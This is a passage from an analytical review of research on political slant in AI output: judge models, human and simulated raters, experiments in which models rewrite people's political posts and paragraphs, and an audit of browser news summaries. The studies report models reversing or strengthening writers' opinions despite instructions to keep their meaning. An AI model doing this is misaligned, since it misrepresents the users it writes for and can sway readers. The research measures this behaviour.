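The true average shift is zero, but the study reports a lean to the left of 0.1. Using the same judge for the source and the output does not remove this error, because its size depends on how partisan the text is, and the model changes that. If the judge instead placed every text 0.1 too far left, subtracting one score from the other would cancel the error.

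A judge can also produce a false lean to the right. Sakhawat and colleagues' models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but 2.0% of far-right content. Suppose a model moves left-wing columns from −0.9 to −0.5 and right-wing columns from +0.9 to +0.5, but the judge scores the right-wing columns +0.5 both before and after. The left-wing columns then seem to move by +0.4 and the right-wing columns not at all, for an average shift of +0.2.

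To catch such errors, researchers can have people score a sample of both sources and outputs, including neutral ones. Overall agreement between the judge and the people is not enough, because the judge may make different errors on sources than on outputs. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method that relates how a judge's ratings differ from human ratings to features of the texts. Adding a second judge with different politics helps only if the two don't share the error.

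### Asking people

Human raters have the best claim to be the standard for how a text comes across to readers, but they are slow, expensive and partisan. Partisans tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side, a pattern known as the hostile media effect. Experts disagree as well. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), two experts labeled news articles and a third person settled their disagreements. Tiredness may not affect ratings much. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), people spent 41% less time on the sixth article than on the first, but their bias ratings did not drift.

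Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, on topics such as school vouchers, tariffs and the death penalty. They then showed people pairs of anonymous answers. Raters said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction the bias ran, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, about 18 per person, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

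*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw a milder one in models from seven. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean toward the Democrats, and raters saw it as slanted that way on 27 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and raters saw it as slanted toward Democrats on six topics, toward Republicans on three and toward neither on 21. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked furthest left in a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025.

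When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral, raters saw less slant. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", so raters may partly have been rewarding hedging. The researchers chose questions that depend mostly on values, and they doubt that raters were simply mistaking facts for slant. But they caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria. Hall told Harrison that people may see an incorrect answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted.

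People rated answers to questions, not summaries. Because there was no source to compare against, the ratings show what slant people saw in the answers but can't be used to calculate a signed shift. The same design would work for summaries if people rated the sources too.

### Simulated readers

Having models simulate the human raters would be much cheaper. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal US news channel. From a pool of 20, they used the ten that conservatives trusted least.

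In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants each rated ten headlines, seeing either the original or the milder version of each at random. The milder wording had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or on their openness to the writer's perspective.

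Feroz and Kunst then gave o3-mini each participant's age, gender, race and attitudes and had it answer as that person. The simulated Republicans rated the milder headlines 0.44 points less biased on a seven-point scale. The real Republicans' ratings of the two sets of headlines differed by 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also showed effects on all four measures that the human readers did not.

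The second experiment let o3-mini reframe the whole headline in a style suited to conservatives. Trump's "attack" became a "recent stance", and the license to discriminate became something that unnamed people "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time the 176 conservative participants did respond, rating the reframed headlines 0.34 points less biased and 0.37 points more trustworthy. They also found them more complete and were more open to the writer's perspective. The 172 liberal participants did not rate them worse on any measure. The simulated conservatives shifted in the same direction as the real ones but more strongly, by 0.96 points for bias and 0.54 for trustworthiness. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

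Simulating a reader is a different task from scoring a text, so these results don't show that every model judge is wrong. The milder headlines did contain milder words, but a study scored only by models can't show whether readers would notice the difference. Researchers also can't correct the models' numbers by dividing them all by the same factor. For conservatives in the second experiment, the simulated effect was nearly three times the human one for bias but only about one and a half times for trustworthiness. In the first experiment, there was no clear human effect. The evidence covers only ten headlines from one outlet and models from one company.

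Ratings also depend on whether people see the texts alone or side by side. When a separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions from the first experiment together, they did rate the milder ones as less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). Paired comparisons like those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall can therefore detect differences that someone reading a single text might miss.

### Four standards of neutrality

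Even a perfect score would not settle what a neutral summary should look like. Suppose 20 residents speak at a council hearing on the rent cap. Sixteen want to repeal it and speak for one minute each, while four want to keep it and speak for twelve minutes each, filling three-quarters of the transcript. The opponents say that construction has fallen by half, but city records show a drop of a tenth. One party on the council supports the cap and the other opposes it. A model's summary gives each side half of the space and repeats the opponents' claim about construction without comment.

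This summary slants against the cap under *fidelity to the source*, because it cuts the supporters' share from 75% to 50%. Its balance is right under the *midpoint between the parties*. It slants toward the cap under *proportional representation*, because supporters were only 20% of the speakers. It favors the opponents under *factual accuracy*, because it repeats their false figure.

Anyone can check fidelity against the source without first deciding where the political center is. Fidelity also suits people who want to know what a columnist thinks or want their own draft polished, since they haven't asked the model to improve the opinion. The signed shift assumes this standard, because a text whose score stays the same has a shift of zero. But a faithful summary of a slanted article is slanted too, and reducing the slant can mean changing what the summary says. Feroz and Kunst had conservatives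 compare the original and reframed headlines, and in 38% of the judgments the conservatives thought a factual claim had changed.

The midpoint between the parties makes most sense when a company serves a whole country with one system and the question is about values. In Hall's essay, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above slanted ones. But the midpoint shifts when the parties change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs. Repeating that evidence now can look left-wing.

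It is also hard to say when an answer is at the midpoint. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that a Washington Post test found left-leaning bias in 80% of ChatGPT's answers. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it included arguments from both sides. The LessWrong essay repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and got a similar result, but the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the Post's 30-word limit and to 34% without any of its writing instructions. The share fell to 15.8% when the essay also excluded questions on which few Republicans or few Democrats hold the view assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Yet when model judges checked answers to the remaining questions for any preference between the two sides, 72.6% still favored the left at least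 somewhat.

Proportional representation suits a council member who missed the hearing and wants to know what the residents think. It counts each person once, so nobody gains influence by talking longer. But the people who attend may not be typical of the city, and the most important objection may come from only one person.

The case for accuracy is that people act on what they read. A resident who believes that construction has halved may vote differently from one who knows it fell by a tenth. Feroz and Kunst warn that reframing could also make readers more receptive to false content. As an example of balance taken too far, Hall cites Gemini's refusal in 2024 to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets. But someone has to decide which facts are settled, and when a summary mixes in rebuttals, readers can no longer see plainly what the source said. For the hearing,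 the model could report the opponents' claim as they made it and add the city's figure in a separate note.

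## Rewriting political opinions

Two large experiments from 2026 examined what models do to political opinions when they write on people's behalf. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave short texts to nine models and scored the results by computer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had three models write for 1,501 people, who could edit the results, and asked 10,017 readers for their impressions of the writers (*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, 2026).

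### Arguments and posts on 13 topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues took their texts from two public collections that label every text by stance. One consists of single sentences, taken from websites, about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The other consists of Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Abortion is in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

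The models drafted posts from the website arguments and improved the Twitter posts, much as LinkedIn's button did. In both tasks, they had a standing instruction to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning" and to write two or three sentences. The 15 rewrites of each Twitter post came from three requests, which were to improve the post, make it more engaging and write a more polished version. Drafting gives a model more freedom because it has to turn one sentence into a whole post.

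Eight of the nine models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They are two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, along with Mistral's Ministral 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The ninth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, is proprietary. Most models refused fewer than 2% of the requests to improve a post, usually because the post was offensive. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which refused 9%.

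To score the texts, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic, each using a different program to turn texts into embeddings. Each classifier averages the embeddings of the human texts in favor and, separately, of those against, then checks which average a new text is closer to. The score, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), combines the five classifiers' confidence that the text is in favor. The combined classifiers got the stance right for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the website arguments.

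The score measures the classifiers' confidence, so it is only a rough guide to how strong an opinion is. A post that scores 0.7 may come from a committed feminist whose joke confused the classifiers. If a model rewrites the joke as a plain statement, the score rises even though the writer's opinion is no stronger.

### Which way the posts moved

The main results exclude rewrites that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original text. In the remaining rewrites of Twitter posts, Gemma 3 12B had a statistically significant lean on every topic, against atheism and in favor of all the others. The other models showed much the same pattern in both tasks, although the lean was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. According to the research team's own announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt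 and colleagues, 2026), the models favored gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and leaned against atheism and the death penalty.

The omitted rewrites show how large the changes can be. This table gives the percentage of rewrites that switched sides for two of the models:

| Topic | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against | Ministral: against to for | Ministral: for to against |
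|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving Twitter posts** | | | | |
| Feminism | 19 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15 | 1 | 50 | 3 |
| Abortion | 6 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Hillary Clinton | 2 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Donald Trump | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Atheism | 4 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| **Drafting from arguments** | | | | |
| Gun control | 21 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| Abortion | 19 | 2 | 33 | 3 |
| Marijuana legalization | 15 | 1 | 33 | 2 |
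| Nuclear energy | 11 | 2 | 29 | 1 |
| Minimum wage | 8 | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| School uniforms | 4 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| Cloning | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Death penalty | 2 | 11 | 2 | 23 |

Suppose a feed contains 100 posts about feminism, 50 in favor and 50 against. If Luna rewrote them all, the classifiers would count about 59 in favor and 41 against. If Ministral rewrote them all, the classifiers would count 79 in favor and 21 against.

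Luna switched sides less often than Ministral on most topics, but a larger model is not always more faithful. Qwen3 32B reversed the position in 36% of its rewrites of posts against feminism, compared with 30% for the smaller Qwen3 8B. On gun control, the larger model reversed positions less often, in 15% of rewrites compared with 18%.

Excluding the reversals removes well over half of Ministral's rewrites of posts against feminism, leaving the ones that changed least. But the patterns across topics and models were similar when the reversals were included.

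The climate figures are less certain than the others because the Twitter collection has few posts by people who reject climate change. Several of the percentages are exact multiples of 1/390, which is consistent with 26 posts rewritten 15 times each. In a sample of that size, a few badly misread posts could change the figures a lot.

Ministral reversed the opinion in one climate post by taking its sarcasm literally. The writer had mocked a warning about cracking ice as "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral's version cited new research on thinning Arctic ice, called the situation alarming and ended with #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974.

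Some reversals can't be explained by sarcasm. Another writer asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3 32B turned this into praise for the experience and wisdom of such a leader, and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. Few users would post that version by mistake, but milder changes are easier to miss. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a feminist's bitter joke about being called ugly as a proud statement about being "unapologetically beautiful". The post's score, already on the feminist side, rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

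### Political side or positive tone

Most of these changes favor the American left. The models moved texts toward feminism, abortion rights, gun control and a minimum wage, and away from the death penalty. But Gemma 3 12B also leaned toward Trump, and both models in the table turned criticism of Trump into support slightly more often than the reverse. The shifts toward nuclear energy and against atheism do not fit a simple left-wing pattern either.

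A preference for positive wording could explain part of the pattern. Posts against Clinton, Trump or feminism are often insults, and a model that replaces insults with something friendlier will tend to move them toward approval. With atheism, the same preference can move posts toward disapproval, because making a post about religion more cheerful can easily make it more religious. Many of the posts labeled as against atheism are about religion rather than atheists, including a list of biblical commandments, thanks for Christ's sacrifice, and a worry about becoming a vicar. Many posts on the atheist side mock religion. When one of them said that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma 3 12B replaced it with a tribute to a story that "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Support for the death penalty is also hard to express in cheerful wording.

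Tone explains the lean on gun control and marijuana less well, because people on either side can argue cheerfully about safety or freedom. If rewrites that were no more positive than their sources showed no lean, the lean would look more like a by-product of politeness.

### The models' own opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the statements with the same classifiers. These scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the leans, so the models' stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the leans. Because the models mostly agreed, the effective sample is closer to a handful of topics than to a large set of independent cases.

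The researchers interpret the correlation as a sign that a model's opinion influences its editing, but the same training data could produce both. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion but edited posts in the opposite direction, so a model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how it will edit.

In another test, the researchers added one of six political identities to Gemma 3 12B's instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". As the identity became more conservative, the lean toward abortion rights weakened and then reversed. More liberal identities made the model more favorable to Clinton and less favorable to Trump.

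This test shows that the scores respond to real political slant, but not that a score of zero means no slant. If the classifiers gave every polished post about abortion an extra 0.1 in favor, the scores would still rise and fall with the model's political identity, but the measured lean under the ordinary instructions would be 0.1 too high.

### How far to trust the scores

No people scored the rewrites, which Tsirtsis and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. They did check whether classifiers built from one collection work on the other. For abortion, the only shared topic, accuracy was 83% or 84% in each direction. This suggests that the classifiers can handle the differences between website arguments and Twitter posts, but both collections contain only human writing, so the classifiers could still misclassify text in the polished, upbeat style of language models.

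Another problem is that the researchers used only source posts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side, but did not filter the rewrites in the same way. On feminism, where the classifiers were 82% accurate, they would probably place some faithful rewrites on the wrong side by chance. These errors would look like compression if they were equally common in both directions, and like a lean if they were not.

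These errors probably do not explain the whole result. The classifiers were 93% accurate on marijuana legalization, yet Ministral reversed a third of the arguments against it. On feminism, Ministral reversed three times as many opposing posts as Luna, as measured by the same classifiers. To produce that difference, the classifiers would have to mislabel text in one model's style much more often than text in the other's.

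The study also provides little evidence about how today's best models edit longer texts. The Twitter posts date from Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and many are only a few words long. Most of the models are small enough to run on modest hardware. Luna had far fewer reversals than Ministral, but one proprietary model is not enough to show that commercial writing tools are generally more faithful.

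### The same person's opinion, with and without AI

Röttger and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 1,501 writers instead of starting with a collection of texts. The writers were British adults chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each received three political statements, such as a call for mandatory COVID-19 vaccination, picked at random from a list of 100. The list had equal numbers of statements aligned with the British left and right.

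For each statement, the writers did the following:

1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. They received an AI paragraph and edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.
5. They chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said that they liked both equally.

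The AI paragraph came from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. The model saw only one of the writer's three answers, which were a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. It wrote a new paragraph if it saw the rating or the bullet points. If it saw the writer's paragraph, it was told either to improve it or to rewrite it, keeping the same length in both cases.

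Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI was involved. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 scales, for a total of 2.9 million ratings. The main comparison is between a writer's own paragraph and the AI paragraph after the writer edited it. It leaves out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers probably wouldn't use the AI version.

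### What readers saw

Readers' impressions differed on all 29 scales. These were some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| **The writer's opinion** | |
| Politically extreme | +4.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.7 |
| **The writing** | |
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| **The writer's character and emotions** | |
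| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +8.9 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Excited | +4.1 |
| Angry | −3.2 |
| Disgusted | −3.1 |
| Fearful | −0.6 |

Only the first of these is a change in political position. Confidence and openness describe how firmly the writer seems to hold an opinion, and the remaining items describe the prose or the writer. The same writers seemed more extreme but less angry, so a calmer tone did not mean a more moderate opinion.

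With AI, readers also judged writers' backgrounds differently. The odds that they placed a writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as great, and in a higher income category 4.4 times as great. The odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as great, but the odds that they thought the writer was White were only 1.1 times as great.

The political effect is small compared with the change in how informative the writing seemed. The effect on confidence is larger, but still only about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings for human paragraphs, so a reader would have trouble detecting it in one text. Röttger and colleagues worry more about the effect of many small changes when large numbers of people use the same tools.

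The AI paragraphs also made writers seem more alike. Ratings varied less than for the human paragraphs on 22 of the 29 scales. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, while the average rose to a point well on the confident side. Ratings of political extremity moved away from the middle on average.

Averaged over the 20 scales that run from 0 to 100, the size of the change was similar for all three models, at 8.4 points for Claude and GPT-4o and 8.3 for DeepSeek. It varied more with what the writer gave the model. The average change was 10.2 points when the model saw only a rating, 9.8 when it saw bullet points, 5.9 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.5 when it rewrote one.

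A full draft therefore only partly protected writers. Ordinary requests such as "improve" and "rewrite" can mean different things. A model asked to improve a paragraph may reasonably make it more informative, even if that changes how readers see the writer. These averages combine all kinds of changes, so they do not show how much of the effect on political extremity remained in the rewrites.

Röttger and colleagues checked whether the AI paragraphs seemed more extreme to readers because the writers really did hold strong opinions and had expressed them badly on their own. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves. On average, the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped, although many writers felt that the AI had expressed their opinion better.

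### Why editing did not solve the problem

The effects were similar in the writers' edited paragraphs and the original AI versions. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged, so there was little opportunity for editing to change the averages.

On a scale from 0 to 100, writers' average acceptance was 80.8 for AI making their writing seem clearer but only 35.0 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. They may not have noticed that their opinions seemed more extreme in their own paragraphs, or may have accepted this to get better prose.

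A follow-up with 669 new writers tested whether a warning would help. Some saw a notice that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. A second group saw a notice about gains in clarity and relevance, a third saw one that mentioned all four effects, and a control group saw no notice. The notices had no statistically significant effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

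That result is evidence against a large effect, but a smaller one is still possible. Each group had fewer than 200 writers. Even if each writer's three choices counted as independent, two groups would have to differ by about nine percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A general notice also leaves the writer to find the problem in the text. Marking the sentences that sound more extreme than the writer's own might work better.

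### Reducing the political effect

In the next study, Röttger and colleagues tried to change the AI's output instead of the writers' behavior. They recruited 769 writers and 2,543 readers and gave the models only bullet points, because that input had produced the strongest effect on political extremity. Without any intervention, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

One intervention was a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. With this instruction, the effect was 6.2 points instead of 7.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the effect remained.

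In the other intervention, the model wrote ten versions of each paragraph. Röttger and colleagues had used the ratings from the main study to train two models that predict readers' judgments. One predicted how extreme each version would seem, and the other used the bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system then chose the version whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph, penalizing versions more for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

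This cut the effect to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen paragraphs also had smaller gains in confidence, clarity and apparent knowledge, even though the researchers had not tried to reduce those.

Text that readers rated as more politically extreme also tended to be rated as more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). The intervention's side effects were largest for the qualities most closely tied to extremity. If a company made its writing tool more faithful in this way, fewer people might like the results. However, the experiment tested only one way of choosing among versions. A system could also look for versions that are clear and confident without being more extreme, if the model can produce them.

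### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the changes affect what readers do. Both used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, one by the writer and one that a model had written from bullet points. The researchers selected 200 pairs in which the ratings of the two paragraphs differed a lot and 200 in which they differed little.

In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. For each paragraph, they had 20 pence and could keep it or give some to the author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they gave and could return part of it. On average, readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more. The gap was 2.49 pence for the pairs that differed a lot and 0.58 pence for those that differed little.

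In the second, 7,996 readers gave their opinions on political statements before and after reading a paragraph about each one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than the human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points for the pairs that differed a lot and was not significant for the others.

The design does not quite establish Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that these effects come from the distortion and not from AI assistance as such. They chose the pairs by how far apart the two paragraphs' ratings were, averaged over 20 scales that include clarity and informativeness. In many of the pairs that differed most, the human paragraph may have been poor. Readers could have trusted and believed the AI version because it contained better reasons, whether or not it misrepresented the writer's opinion.

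### Direction and distance

In both experiments, telling models to preserve the writer's meaning was not enough to make them do so, and models from different companies changed texts in similar ways. The readers' ratings also suggest that AI makes writing more positive, as many of the rewritten Twitter posts show.

The agreement on stronger opinions is less exact. Classifiers are more confident when a post is easier to recognize as support or opposition, and readers tend to see clearer writers as more extreme. Clearer prose could therefore account for some of the apparent increase in strength, but it could not by itself explain why many more posts switch toward feminism than away from it.

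Tsirtsis and colleagues set out to measure that difference in direction. The extremity ratings in the other experiment measure distance from the middle, whichever side the writer is on. Suppose a model moves a left-wing writer and a right-wing writer each 5 points to the left. The left-wing writer now seems 5 points more extreme and the right-wing writer 5 points less, so the average change in extremity is zero even though both moved left. If the model instead moves each of them 5 points away from the middle, the average change in extremity is 5 and the average shift to the left or right is zero.

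The 4.3-point increase is therefore evidence that models do not always make opinions more moderate. It does not indicate whether they favor the left or the right.

The writers' behavior is also relevant to the rewrites that Tsirtsis and colleagues left out. The writers accepted most AI paragraphs without editing them, so many small shifts in stance could plausibly reach readers. But they had just spent time explaining their opinions and would probably have noticed a complete reversal. Someone who clicks a button to improve a sarcastic post may check the result less carefully.

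The balanced list of 100 statements would also suit a direct test for a lean, because no single topic, such as feminism, would dominate the result. Readers would place both paragraphs on a scale from against to in favor.

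## Summaries of partisan news

The models that improved Twitter posts often made the opinions in them stronger, but browsers that summarize political news usually reduce its slant. Xia and colleagues compared 13,777 articles with 41,331 summaries by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and found that the browsers toned down slanted articles more often than they added slant to neutral ones. However, the browsers removed praise of Republicans more often than criticism of Republicans, and Edge toned down right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones.

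### How the audit worked

The articles came from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The left-leaning group included MSNBC and *The New York Times*, the center group included the Associated Press and Reuters, and the right-leaning group included Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 articles with political headlines from each outlet, published between January 2024 and June 2025.

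In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and asked for a summary using the browser's default button or prompt. Every article got a new conversation so that earlier articles could not influence the summary. The researchers kept an article only if all three browsers returned a valid summary, so comparisons between browsers involve the same texts. They also checked screenshots, because Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary of a page that a CAPTCHA had blocked it from reading.

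Two more outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, were excluded from the audit because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. The audit therefore doesn't show how browsers would summarize those sites, though the refusals are themselves a difference in treatment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the ideology of every article and summary from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and the text's stance toward each party as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive). It also scored anger and fear from 0 to 2. A smaller classifier, trained on more than six million news posts from Facebook, labeled the language as negative or not.

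The numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles were close, although choosing equal numbers of outlets did not guarantee this. GPT-5.2 labeled 2,919 articles as left-leaning, 2,477 as right-leaning and 8,381 as neutral. The average ideology score was −0.02, so the average signed shift is a fair estimate of a lean.

### Slanted and neutral articles

Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning articles received a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 5.3% received a slanted summary. Xia and colleagues also report a rate of 2.6% for neutral articles, but this appears to be the average of the rates of left and right slant in their summaries, which is half the total.

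The averages hide large differences between browsers. The last two rows of this table follow from the label counts that Xia and colleagues published:

| | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning articles toned down | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning articles toned down | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Change in the number of slanted texts | −36% | −18% | −5% |
| Average signed shift in ideology | −0.044 | +0.011 | +0.015 |

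Edge compressed the news and leaned left. Chrome compressed it about half as much, with almost no lean. Comet hardly compressed it. It toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles but gave so many neutral ones a slant that the number of slanted texts fell only from 5,396 to 5,135.

Even Edge's average shift is small, about 1% of the scale's length. That average includes the neutral articles, most of which didn't shift. Edge toned down over half of the right-leaning articles, so a reader who mostly opens those would notice a larger change.

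Fact-checking Edge's summaries would not have revealed this. Edge was the most accurate of the three browsers, with the articles supporting 88.3% of the sentences in its summaries. Its accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning outlets (88.5%) and right-leaning ones (88.0%).

The direction also depended on the topic. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones. They gave left-leaning summaries to 14% of neutral articles about gender and diversity programs, and right-leaning summaries to 3%.

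Xia and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to move toward the party that voters associate with a topic, although immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, doesn't fit this pattern. Some of the pattern could come from the scoring. The instructions to GPT-5.2 listed support for immigration, reproductive rights and LGBTQ+ rights as signs of left-leaning reporting, which may have made it more likely to score short texts on those topics as slanted.

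### How much of this could be scoring error

To validate the scores, two people labeled 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2's labels matched one person's 80% of the time for ideology, 92% for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans. The two people agreed with each other about as often (79%, 93% and 86%).

An error rate of 20% could in principle explain all the toning down. If the browsers changed nothing, GPT-5.2 mislabeled a random fifth of all texts by one step, and its errors on an article and its summary were unrelated, many articles labeled as slanted would really be neutral. Their summaries would usually get the correct label, so more than 40% of the articles labeled as slanted would seem toned down, compared with about 31% in the audit.

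But the same assumptions predict that about 26% of neutral articles would seem to acquire a slant, and only 5.3% did. GPT-5.2 must therefore be more consistent than the 80% suggests. It probably often disagrees with the human annotator in the same way about an article and its summary, so those errors cancel out.

Comparing the shifts in each direction gives a better estimate of how much of the toning down could be random error. If the browsers changed nothing and GPT-5.2 made the same kinds of errors on articles and summaries, about as many texts would move from slanted to neutral as from neutral to slanted. In the average browser, about 1,650 articles became less slanted and about 440 neutral ones became slanted. Random error could thus account for about a quarter of the toning down on average, but for most of it in Comet and very little in Edge.

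The results for different outlets also suggest some random error in GPT-5.2's scores. Browsers toned down 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets. A "right-leaning" label is more likely to be wrong when the article comes from a left-leaning outlet such as MSNBC, so it is more likely to disappear when GPT-5.2 scores the summary. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% became right-leaning and 1% became left-leaning, perhaps because some of them had a slant that GPT-5.2 had missed. The browsers may also have responded to the outlet's name.

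Comparing the flows can't detect errors that affect only summaries, and GPT-5.2's instructions make one such error likely. It was told to judge the author's own framing and ignore viewpoints that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". This is sensible for a news report, but a summary of an opinion column describes someone else's viewpoint almost by definition. GPT-5.2 could therefore rate "The columnist calls the rent cap a mistake" as neutral, even though the sentence faithfully reports the columnist's position.

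Some of the measured compression may therefore come from adding "the article argues that" to an opinion, which attributes the opinion to the article but does not remove it. The validation would not reveal this problem if the human annotators followed the same definition, and Xia and colleagues do not report agreement separately for articles and summaries.

### Praise and criticism of the parties

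The clearest difference between the two sides appears in the stances toward the parties. This table gives the percentage of articles whose stance the browsers toned down:

| Article's stance | Articles | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2 | 53 | 40 | 31 |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9 | 37 | 38 | 30 |
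| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3 | 37 | 33 | 30 |

The browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats at nearly the same rate, but they toned down praise of Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of them.

Even so, the summaries were on average slightly more favorable to Republicans than the articles. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average stance rose by 0.039 for Republicans and by 0.034 for Democrats. Critical articles about Republicans outnumbered favorable ones by five to one, so softening a small share of the criticism raised the average more than softening a large share of the praise lowered it. If favorable and critical articles had been equally common, the same rates would have shifted their average stance by about −0.09 for Republicans and −0.01 for Democrats, so by that measure the browsers lean against Republicans.

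Scoring errors complicate this comparison because favorable articles about Republicans are rare. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrongly labels 2% of the 8,739 articles that are neutral toward Republicans as favorable and another 2% as critical. Each group of 175 mislabeled articles would make up 21% of the articles labeled favorable but only 4% of those labeled critical. Most of these false labels would disappear when GPT-5.2 scored the summaries, so praise would seem to fade much more often than criticism. The 17-point difference between the two error shares is close to the measured gap of 18.6 points.

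The total number of texts with each label is less sensitive to this problem, because new errors in the summaries replace the old ones in the articles. The totals changed as follows:

| Stance | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Critical of Republicans | −20% | −19% | −15% |
| Favorable to Democrats | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Critical of Democrats | −33% | −25% | −22% |

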